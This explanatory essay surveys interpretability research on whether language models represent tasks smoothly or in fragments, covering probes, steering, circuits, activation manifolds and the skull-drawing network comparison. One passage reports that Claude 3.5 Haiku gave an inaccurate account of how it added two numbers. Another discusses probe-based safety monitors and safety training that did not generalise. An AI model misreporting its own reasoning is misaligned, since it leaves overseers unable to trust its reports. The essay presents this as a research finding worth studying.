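# Smooth or fragmented: how language models represent a task internally, and how to test it

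## What smooth and fragmented mean, and where to look for them in a language model

A language model is a program that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Over trillions of predictions, a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation slightly more likely each time. Nobody specifies how the model should add two numbers, put a verb in the past tense or recognise a dangerous request. Researchers have to work out after training how it does these things, and two models that answer equally well may do them very differently.

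A model's representation of a task is the way it lays out information about the task so that later stages of its computation can use it. A representation is smooth if related cases share structure and a small change in the case brings a small, predictable change in the model's internal state and behaviour. It is fragmented if separate pieces with no common structure handle different cases of the same task. On an intermediate view, a representation consists of many pieces, each smooth within its own region. The difference may show only on edge cases, which are valid but rare instances where a rule learned from ordinary instances may fail. For example, the year 1900 is divisible by four but had no 29 February.

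### Why correct answers do not settle the question

Suppose two programs add single digits. One applies the school rule, adding column by column and carrying where necessary. The other looks up the answer in a table of 100 entries, one for each pair from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. They agree on every single-digit sum, so a tester could check all 100 and still not know which program was running. They differ on 10 + 3, where the rule gives 13 and the table has no entry. A larger test has the same problem, because a table of 10,000 entries would cover every pair of numbers below 100. The programs would then differ only on sums outside that range, such as 100 + 3.

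The same ambiguity occurs in trained networks. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) examines a model that solves algebra puzzles from facts in its input. Given "dp", the model can reach the correct answer, p, by copying "dp = p" from earlier in the input, or by using "dc = c" to work out that d is an identity element, which leaves its partner unchanged. To tell such methods apart, the researchers built five sets of puzzles, each designed to test one algorithm. The model scored 97 to 100 per cent on almost all of them but only 60 per cent on the puzzles that required associativity (regrouping a chain of operations). An average over random puzzles could easily have hidden that weakness.

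A model's description of its method can differ from what it computes, so asking it is no substitute for examining its internals. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum. Another gets the last digit exactly, from a memorised table of one-digit sums in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

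Two systems can match in behaviour even more closely than the two adders do. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of networks that draw almost the same butterfly with very different internal activity. To tell such systems apart, an experimenter has to look at their internal activity or choose inputs for which the internal differences affect the output.

### The parts of a model

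Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A model first splits text like this into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, for instance from "Dallas" to the final "is", and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The list of numbers at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

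In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, the blocks do not overwrite one another's work. Each reads from a running vector at its token position, the residual stream, and adds its result back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update at layer $l$ as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

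Each block only adds to the token's vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the contributions of all the blocks. A researcher can therefore examine each block's contribution separately.

An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property increases or decreases. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an example from Anthropic's summary, a user tells the model how much Tylenol they have taken and asks for advice. As the stated dose rises towards life-threatening amounts, the activation just before the reply moves further along the "afraid" direction and back along the "calm" one. Other researchers have found directions for refusal, sentiment and truth, according to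 *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026).

To find a direction, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the results. The outcome depends heavily on what they train the probe to distinguish. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes trained to tell white pieces from black ones were 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but accuracy rose to 99 per cent when they were trained to tell "my" pieces from "your" pieces, because the model represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

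A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. In steering, the experimenter changes activations during a run, usually by adding a vector, and observes the effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats this as a direct test of whether a direction affects behaviour or merely correlates with it. In the best-known case, which Lee and colleagues also cite, researchers amplified an internal signal for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge.

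A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers have found to produce its behaviour on a task. In the Dallas example, signals for "Dallas" activate signals for "Texas", which combine with signals for "capital" to promote "Austin". To check this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas signals and switched on California signals from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut to "Austin" alongside the two-step route, so more than one mechanism can contribute to a single answer.

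### Four things that "smooth" can describe

Researchers use words like "smooth" for at least four properties, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

Geometry concerns how activations are arranged. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives the usual definition of smooth geometry: small variations in the input should lead to small, predictable changes in the representation, and inputs with similar meanings should lie at nearby points. The Tylenol example fits this definition well. A smooth arrangement can be curved. Lee and colleagues list studies that found days and months arranged in circles and numbers in a spiral. When activations lie on or near a curved surface like this, with fewer dimensions than the space around it, researchers call the surface an activation manifold.

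Output response is how a model's output changes when an experimenter moves an activation and leaves the text unchanged. Activations can form a neat line while later layers process its two halves differently, with a sudden switch in the middle. The response also depends on the path along which the activation is moved. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering along the curved geometry moves the output smoothly from one set of predictions to another, while the effects of straight-line steering on curved representations are less clear.

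Another question is whether different cases share a direction. For example, a model's activations might have a high first entry for true statements about cities and a high second entry for true statements about arithmetic. A probe could then be perfect on one topic and useless on the other. Researchers test for a shared direction by finding a direction on one kind of case and trying it on another. If it also works on the new kind, they say it transfers. Steering vectors and circuits can transfer too.

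Different cases may or may not also share a mechanism, meaning that the same circuit handles them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for one variant of a task often fail on another variant of the same task. The addition table in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why one has to check which cases use a component as well as what kind of component it is. Taken alone, the table is the piecemeal lookup program from the toy example, but the model uses it in very different cases. It uses the table inside two-digit sums, and the entry for 6 plus 9 is also active when it predicts the year in a citation, where a volume number ending in 6 and a journal's starting point ending in 9 imply a year ending in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the entry for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

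A model can therefore be smooth in one sense and fragmented in another. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two properties of its input, one by a simple linear rule and one by a highly nonlinear rule. It classified both correctly on every new input. But in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in the activations and the hard one for about 5 per cent. A plot of the main axes of variation shows clear clusters for the easy property and almost no sign of the hard one. Judging by geometry alone would therefore greatly understate how well the network had learned the hard property.

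Geometry can also suggest the wrong mechanism. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 into February. The model uses shared machinery for calendar sums and ordinary sums. A plot of the months alone would not reveal this, and the circle it shows suggests instead that the model adds six months by going halfway round.

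Reading a property from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) includes a case in which probes on OLMo-2-1B recovered a quantity accurately, but interventions on that quantity didn't change the output as they should have. On medical tasks, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation (r = −0.002) between a probe's confidence on a case and the effect of steering on that case.

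Lee and colleagues propose a definition that keeps these claims apart. Fix a model, a location in it, a property $y$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs. The model linearly represents the property there if some weights $W$ and offset $b$ predict it from the activation $h(x)$ with an average loss below a chosen tolerance $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))\big] \le \tau$$

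Supporting the further claim that the model uses that representation requires an intervention. For edge cases, the important part of the inequality is the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If only one input in ten thousand is unusual, a probe can satisfy the inequality and still fail on every unusual input, because those failures barely change the average. Most experiments also measure only one of the four properties. For example, if a probe transfers successfully, that is evidence for a shared direction, but it doesn't establish whether the output responds smoothly or whether one circuit performs the task.

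### Jagged tasks and jagged representations

Some tasks have exceptions. "Jump" becomes "jumped", but "go" becomes "went", which a learner could not predict from other English verbs. *How do we get there?* (2022) calls such tasks quasi-regular, meaning systematic but with many exceptions. A model that stores "went" as a separate item has not missed a pattern, because the task itself is jagged there. A representation is jagged only when it treats piecemeal a task that one rule would cover, as the lookup table does with addition.

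Linguists and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about which kind of representation goes with the English past tense, a jagged task. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) trained a single network on regular and irregular verbs together, without explicit rules. Pinker and Prince (1988) argued for two modules, a rule for regular verbs and a memory lookup for the exceptions. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) revisits their proposal. Both sides accepted that "went" is an exception, so the existence of exceptions could not settle the debate.

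Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, control the jaggedness of a task with a number, $\varepsilon$. Each training example is a random vector $x$ with $d$ entries and a label of +1 or −1. With probability $1 - \varepsilon$, the label follows a hidden rule, $y = \text{sign}(w_\star \cdot x / \sqrt{d})$. Otherwise, it is a coin flip, a "fact" that the learner can only memorise. Half the coin flips agree with the rule by chance, so a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the labels contradict it. The learner is then tested on both applying the rule to new inputs and recalling the coin flips it saw.

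With enough spare capacity, one learner can both learn a rule and memorize its exceptions. In simple learners with fixed internal features, the best settings for learning the rule can worsen recall of the exceptions, but this trade-off was much smaller in deeper networks that learned their own features on an image task. Exceptions therefore don't have to spoil what a model learns about the regular part of a task. These tests measure only errors, so they don't show whether the networks stored the rule and the exceptions in separate places. A language model's mistake on "went" is weak evidence of a fragmented representation, while a mistake on 10 + 3 is much better evidence because the rule covers it.

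### Where the difference matters

Developers build monitors, edits and safety training mostly from ordinary cases, and then rely on them in unusual ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. A fragmented representation could be the cause, but so could the way a standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens. Twenty suspicious tokens make up a tenth of a 200-token prompt but only a thousandth of a 20,000-token prompt. A new design that picks out the highest-scoring tokens did better on long inputs, which suggests that the probe was at least part of the problem. Google used the findings in the monitors it now runs on Gemini.

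Edits carry a similar risk. A researcher may try to correct a fact by changing the parameters where the model seems to store it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that changes elsewhere can sometimes alter the same knowledge, even when there is strong evidence for one location, and that some models contain many independent clusters of components that do the same job. An edit to one cluster might pass a test that uses the usual wording of a question but leave the old answer in place for another wording.

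The gap has already appeared in safety training. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests reduced misbehaviour on that test, but not on separate automated audits. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow, and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, generalised better. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, however, trained one version of a model on texts about well-behaved AIs and another on texts about badly behaved ones, partway through development, and the two scored similarly on realistic chat and agent tests. All these results are about behaviour, and could come from a fragmented representation of good conduct or from a smooth one that the training barely changed.

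## The view that representations are smooth

A language model has to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Proponents of the smooth view argue that training therefore favours layouts that many cases can share. A rare case then needs no mechanism of its own, because its position in the layout follows from those of related cases.

### Concepts that add up

In its simplest form, the idea uses only straight lines. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is a sum of concept vectors. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

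$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for an input $x$, $w_j$ is a fixed vector for concept $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ is the degree to which the concept is present. The sum is sparse, meaning nearly all the $\rho_j$ are zero for any one input. A French sentence about a volcano would have non-zero values for "French", "volcano" and a few other concepts.

The formula also predicts activations for combinations of concepts that were absent from the training text. Suppose the training text included French and mentioned volcanoes, but never in French. The activation for a French sentence about a volcano should still be roughly $w_F + w_V$. If both vectors have length 1 and $w_F \cdot w_V = 0.05$, a probe that computes $w_V \cdot h$ gives 1.05 for this sentence and 0.05 for a French sentence about something else. The corresponding scores in English are 1 and 0, so a cut-off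 of 0.5 chosen on English text also works in French. With 1,000 concepts, the model needs only 1,000 vectors to represent all 499,500 possible pairs.

A space with thousands of dimensions can contain a great many nearly perpendicular vectors, so a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions as long as few are present at once. Researchers call this superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularized the hypothesis. According to Lee and colleagues, two new papers mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2022, and 447 did in 2025.

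The best-known evidence comes from older work on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. The step from "king" to "queen" is about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Vectors from a system called GloVe solved 75 per cent of such analogies on one test, but fewer than 30 per cent on a larger benchmark. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept a model uses has a direction, from a weak form, in which some do. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, but the way models represent calendar concepts is evidence against the strong form.

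### From lines to circles

A straight line that puts the days of the week in order places Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, even though they are adjacent days. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each concept a small subspace instead of a line. It writes the model's activation as the sum $h(x) = \sum_i V_i f_i(x)$, where $f_i$ is a short list of numbers and the matrix $V_i$ places it in activation space. A feature $f_i$ counts as truly multi-dimensional only if it can't be split into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might.

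They looked for such concepts with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a long list. They grouped vectors pointing in similar directions and looked at the activations each group rebuilt. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on an automatic score for how hard a group is to split.

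They then asked models which day or month falls a given time after another. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. To test whether the circle mattered, the researchers overwrote the position on it and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. So the circle encodes which day the question mentions. How the model then does the sum is a separate question, as Goodfire's finding about August and ordinary addition shows. GPT-2 also had the circles but got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right.

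Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask what distance along such a curve means. They treat a concept as a set of values $z$ with a distance $d$ between them. For dates, that is the number of days apart, going the shorter way round the year. A map $\phi$ takes each value to a vector of length 1, and they assume that it is continuous and never sends two values to the same vector. They also assume that, for nearby values, the similarity of two vectors depends only on the distance between the values, through some smooth function $g$ that falls as the distance grows:

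$$\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z') = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad g'(0) < 0$$

It follows that length along the curve is proportional to distance between concepts:

1. For two vectors of length 1, the squared gap is $\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2\,\phi(z)\cdot\phi(z') = 2 - 2g(d^2)$.
2. A vector's similarity to itself is 1, so $g(0)=1$, and for small $d$ we have $g(d^2) \approx 1 + g'(0)\,d^2$.
3. Putting this into the first line gives $\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\| \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; d$. A small step in the concept produces a step in the activation that is a fixed multiple as long.
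4. Now cut a path of length $L$ into $n$ small steps and add them up. The error in each step is at most of order $(L/n)^2$, so the total error is of order $L^2/n$ and vanishes as $n$ grows.

The length of the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the length of the path through the concept. On a perfect circle of seven days, this factor is $2\pi/7$, or about 0.90 per day. Monday to Thursday is exactly three times as far as Monday to Tuesday along the circle, but only about 2.2 times as far in a straight line. Someone who measured straight-line distance would wrongly conclude that the model distorts the distances between days.

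The theory fits curves in real models, though sometimes only after adjustment. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years are further apart, so distance is not proportional to the number of years. When Modell and colleagues measured time on a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation reached 0.99. They chose that scale after the ordinary calendar scale had failed, which makes the high correlation weaker evidence for the theory. For dates in an OpenAI embedding model, the correlation was 0.97 on the ordinary calendar scale, while colours fitted only weakly.

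Distance along the curve also corresponds to differences in behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* measured this in Llama 3.1 8B. For questions about people's ages, distance along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.999 with distance along the matching curve of output probabilities, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distance between activations. The correlation for distance along the curve was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. These results are close to what the definition of a smooth representation requires.

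### Why training would produce these shapes

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to a regularity in text. How often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, then

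$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

Write these excess co-occurrences out as a table of months against months, and each row is the row above shifted along by one place. The main patterns of variation in a table like that are always sine and cosine waves. Word-embedding models learn precisely the main patterns of their co-occurrence table, so each month gets coordinates of the form

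$$\big[a_1\cos(\pi x),\ a_1\sin(\pi x),\ a_2\cos(2\pi x),\ a_2\sin(2\pi x),\ \dots\big], \qquad a_n \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where $x$ runs from −1 to 1 over the year and $\sigma$ measures how slowly the association between months fades with distance. The first two coordinates trace a circle. Later ones add faster ripples, and because $a_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows, the ripples are smaller. The same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve for historical years. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends it to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that produces the circle of fifths.

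The proof covers only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also match those inside large language models. In a further test that is important for rare cases, Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics and trained embeddings on what remained. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out the ambiguous "May"), because other words carried the same information. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, and together such words determine each month's position. They proved that when enough seasonal words share the pattern, deleting the entries for a small, fixed number of them makes almost no difference.

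Prieto and colleagues trace the same circle to the shortage of room. They trained a small network to compress a record of which of 10,000 words appear in a passage into 1,000 numbers, and then to rebuild the record. Months that often appear together got overlapping vectors, and so did "December" and "Christmas", because the presence of one helps the network rebuild the other. As the researchers gave the network more numbers, this shared structure faded. The months moved to separate, perpendicular directions first, and the Roman numerals stayed in order for longer. Clusters of related words reappeared when training included weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. On this account, smoothness results from pressure to economise, and a concept with enough room of its own may lose that smoothness.

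### Tracking position in a line of text

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study first published in October 2025, gives the most detailed case of a model computing with a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens with no indication of how many characters each contains. It has to add up their lengths, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

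The researchers averaged the early-layer activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe could read the count almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.985) even though the curve was not a straight line. The researchers explain the curve as a compromise between giving each count its own direction, which would use too many dimensions, and placing all the counts on a single line, where neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart.

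A curve can also be rotated, and some of the model's attention heads rotate the curve for the current count. An attention head compares the current position with earlier ones and copies information from those that match. The rotation lines up each count with a slightly larger line width, so the match is strongest when the line is nearly full. Since the rotation acts on the whole curve, one head can work for every line width. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the characters remaining. Late in the model, that estimate and the length of the next word lie on nearly perpendicular axes, so a single flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary built this way had an AUROC of 0.91 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

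Two interventions support this account. In the first, deleting the six-dimensional subspace badly damaged predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the second, the prompt had reached 42 characters of a 50-character line, and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for a different count. The model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly, even when they made this change only within the six dimensions.

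Gurnee and colleagues also deliberately disrupted the mechanism by inserting the characters "@@" into the aluminum prompt. In listings of changes to computer code, these characters mark a place where a count might sensibly restart. They drew the attention of the counting heads and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and those that did serious damage mostly came from code. So a smooth representation can still fail on an unusual input if the components that feed it process that input incorrectly. The study did not cover cases such as footnote commands, links and documents whose line width varies.

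### The argument from scale

Many of these results come from small or old models, and proponents of the smooth view expect larger ones to do better. Their best-known argument is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, whatever the architecture and whether the data are images or text. Huh and colleagues give three reasons. The more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations will serve all of them. A larger model can search a wider range of solutions, so it is more likely to find the best one. And deep networks tend towards simple solutions, more strongly as they grow. Each of these would make a model less likely to represent a task as a patchwork of special cases.

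Huh and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of which captioned pictures are neighbours in language models and in vision models. The neighbours matched more closely for better language models, but the match was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1. They also argue that the common end point reflects how often things occur together in the world, the kind of statistic Karkada and colleagues use to derive the circles.

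How much convergence one finds depends on what counts as the same representation. Stretching an activation space changes its angles and distances, but a linear probe can still read everything it could before. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about representations has to specify which such changes it ignores, and they extend the argument to the Platonic hypothesis. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up to the line-breaking study, found that model size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks. Even strong agreement between models about typical pictures would be little evidence that they agree about rare ones, which barely affect an average over neighbours.

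### What ordered concepts can show about exceptions

Days, months and character counts have a natural order, and all their values are common in text. A critic can fairly object that these concepts are the most likely to look smooth, and that they provide little evidence about tasks with rare exceptions. Engels and colleagues concede that they don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

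Even the weekday circle may be less smooth than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them tiny. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly pulled the activation towards the centre of the circle, on the side of one day or the other, so it did not fill the gaps between days either.

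They also collected nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day. After they subtracted the shift that each context applies equally to all seven days, the activations fell into seven separate clusters. The arcs between the days seem to be an artefact of drawing a curve through seven points. Gupta and colleagues note that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and they did not test continuous concepts such as colour.

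Defenders of the smooth view can reasonably reply that the evidence goes beyond concepts with a few values, since line position has 150 values and the same heads handle them at any width. The view requires related cases to share structure, so it can hold even though nothing lies between Monday and Tuesday. Rare cases could benefit from this sharing, because the deleted month statistics show that a word with few direct links to its neighbours can still get the right position from everything else it occurs with. The additive formula doesn't require concepts to be ordered, and the studies that Lee and colleagues list report directions for unordered concepts such as grammatical gender and refusal.

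I​n my​ reading of the evidence this

 reply works well for cases that are merely rare and less well for true exceptions. For relations that seldom appear in text, such as a company and its chief executive, one of the studies Lee and colleagues list found no linear representation at all. An exception is also, by definition, a case whose neighbours are misleading. On a smooth curve of years, 1900 lies between 1896 and 1904, which were both leap years. Marking it as different takes a sharp change at a single point, and in Karkada and colleagues' formula sharp changes depend on the fast ripples, which have the smallest amplitudes.

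A defender can answer that the model might add a separate vector for "century year", which later layers could combine with the position on the curve. It is unclear whether the model would learn that vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* found that when two concepts nearly always occur together and there is room for only one, a network stores what they have in common and drops the difference. "Divisible by four" and "leap year" are such a pair, since they agree for every year from 1901 to 2099.

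## The view that representations are fragmented

Exceptions such as the year 1900 are a problem for the smooth view. Supporters of the fragmented view think a model may handle even the regular cases of a task in separate pieces, because training rewards correct answers equally whether they come from a single rule or a patchwork.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give the best-known statement of this view, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. "Representational optimism" is their term for the hope that good representations develop on their own as developers add data and computing power, which is roughly what the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts. They don't claim to have refuted this optimism, and the most detailed evidence in their position paper comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture.

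### Fracture and entanglement

In their terms, a representation is fractured if it splits a single concept, such as how to add numbers, into disconnected pieces. The model then uses different pieces in different contexts, so it has several mechanisms when one could do the same job. A representation is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. For example, in an image generator, the neurons that change hair colour might also change the foliage in the background.

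The opposite is a unified factored representation. "Unified" means that each key capability has one unbroken function, and "factored" means that independent capabilities don't interfere with each other. Kumar and colleagues compare this form to clean software that defines each function once and reuses it, and they compare a fractured representation to code full of copied passages and special cases. They treat the unified factored form as an ideal that real networks may never fully reach.

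Fracture alone is enough to make a representation fragmented. If a model counted bricks with one mechanism and apples with another, its representation of counting would be fractured even if it always got the total right. If the kind of object also distorted the total, the representation would be entangled as well.

The two camps also interpret superposition differently. Proponents of the smooth view see it as an efficient way to fit many concepts into limited space, while Kumar and colleagues think it is probably a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry. Sheppard and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the original, are more cautious and don't claim that a representation is bad because people find it hard to interpret.

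### Two networks that draw the same skull

The central experiment compares two networks that produce the same image of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates $x$ and $y$ and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running the network at every position produces a picture of its response to every input in its domain, which nobody could display for a language model. Each neuron's activation can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

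The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then altered and combined the networks that generated them to make the next 15. NEAT starts with small networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections. The site set no target, and visitors could continue from pictures that others had published. In the skull's ancestors, left-right symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything that looked like a skull.

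Kumar and colleagues made the comparison in four steps:

1. They converted the evolved network, an irregular web of connections, into a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. Where a connection skipped several layers, they added neurons that pass the value along unchanged.
2. They took the same layered design, gave it random weights (the strengths of its connections), and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method of small corrective adjustments. The target was the skull's colour at each of 256 × 256 positions, and training ran for 100,000 steps.
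3. They drew the activation picture of every neuron in both networks.
4. They varied individual weights in each network and watched how the skull changed. They call this a weight sweep.

Because of the conversion, the evolved solution is one possible setting of the trained network's weights, so training could in principle have found it. Gradient descent on the original irregular network got stuck in all three attempts and never reproduced the skull.

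In the layered design, gradient descent reproduced the skull almost perfectly, but the neuron pictures of the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some neurons correspond to the overall shape of the skull and others to the eyes, nose or mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, symmetry is missing from all 12 layers below the output. Many of its neurons show fine, irregular patterns that look little like a skull and combine into the right picture only at the end.

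### What changing one weight does

A simplified case shows why a weight sweep can reveal a difference that the finished picture hides. Suppose a network receives the horizontal position only through a neuron that computes $g(x) = 2e^{-x^2} - 1$, one of the functions available to Picbreeder networks. This function has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so the picture has the form

$$I(x,y) = F\big(g(x),\, y;\, w\big)$$

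and is symmetric for every value of a later weight $w$. A fractured network might instead draw the two halves separately:

$$I(x,y) = \begin{cases} A(x,y;\,u) & \text{if } x < 0 \\ B(x,y;\,v) & \text{if } x \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

Training can find values of $u$ and $v$ that make the halves match exactly. Changing $u$ then alters only the left half. Although the two networks draw the same picture at their trained weights, their pictures differ once a weight changes.

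The sweeps followed this pattern. In the evolved skull network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. Two networks that draw an apple showed entanglement more clearly. One weight in the evolved version swung the stem around the top of the apple, while weights in the trained version that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. Kumar and colleagues printed sweeps chosen to show both networks at their best while staying representative, and they published all the others.

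The sweeps, however, change the network, not its inputs. Both networks give the right colour at every position, so neither fails on an unusual input. The link to edge cases depends on a further argument. Where training examples are scarce, a model has to extend a rule it learned elsewhere, which it can't do reliably if it learned the rule only in local pieces. This is plausible, but the skull experiment can't test it because training covered the whole picture.

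### How fair the comparison is

One objection is that the trained skull network might be well organised along combinations of neurons, which pictures of single neurons don't reveal. The directions that researchers find in language models are usually such combinations. Kumar and colleagues redrew the trained network along the directions in which its activations vary most, and the pictures looked slightly more orderly but nothing like those of the evolved network. They also moved groups of weights in random directions, which has the same effect as changing one weight after a random rotation of the activations. As before, the evolved network's picture changed in meaningful ways and the trained network's became distorted.

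This answers the objection fairly well for rotations, but it doesn't rule out a more complicated rearrangement. They also trained networks made only of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Those networks were disorderly too, so the unusual mix of functions in Picbreeder networks is not the cause of the disorder.

Another difficulty is that the two skulls differ in several ways. People guided the evolution of one, which NEAT built up from a small network without a fixed target. To separate these factors, Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as explicit targets and no human guidance. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that a fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm. The evidence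 is indirect, since a larger network is not necessarily fractured.

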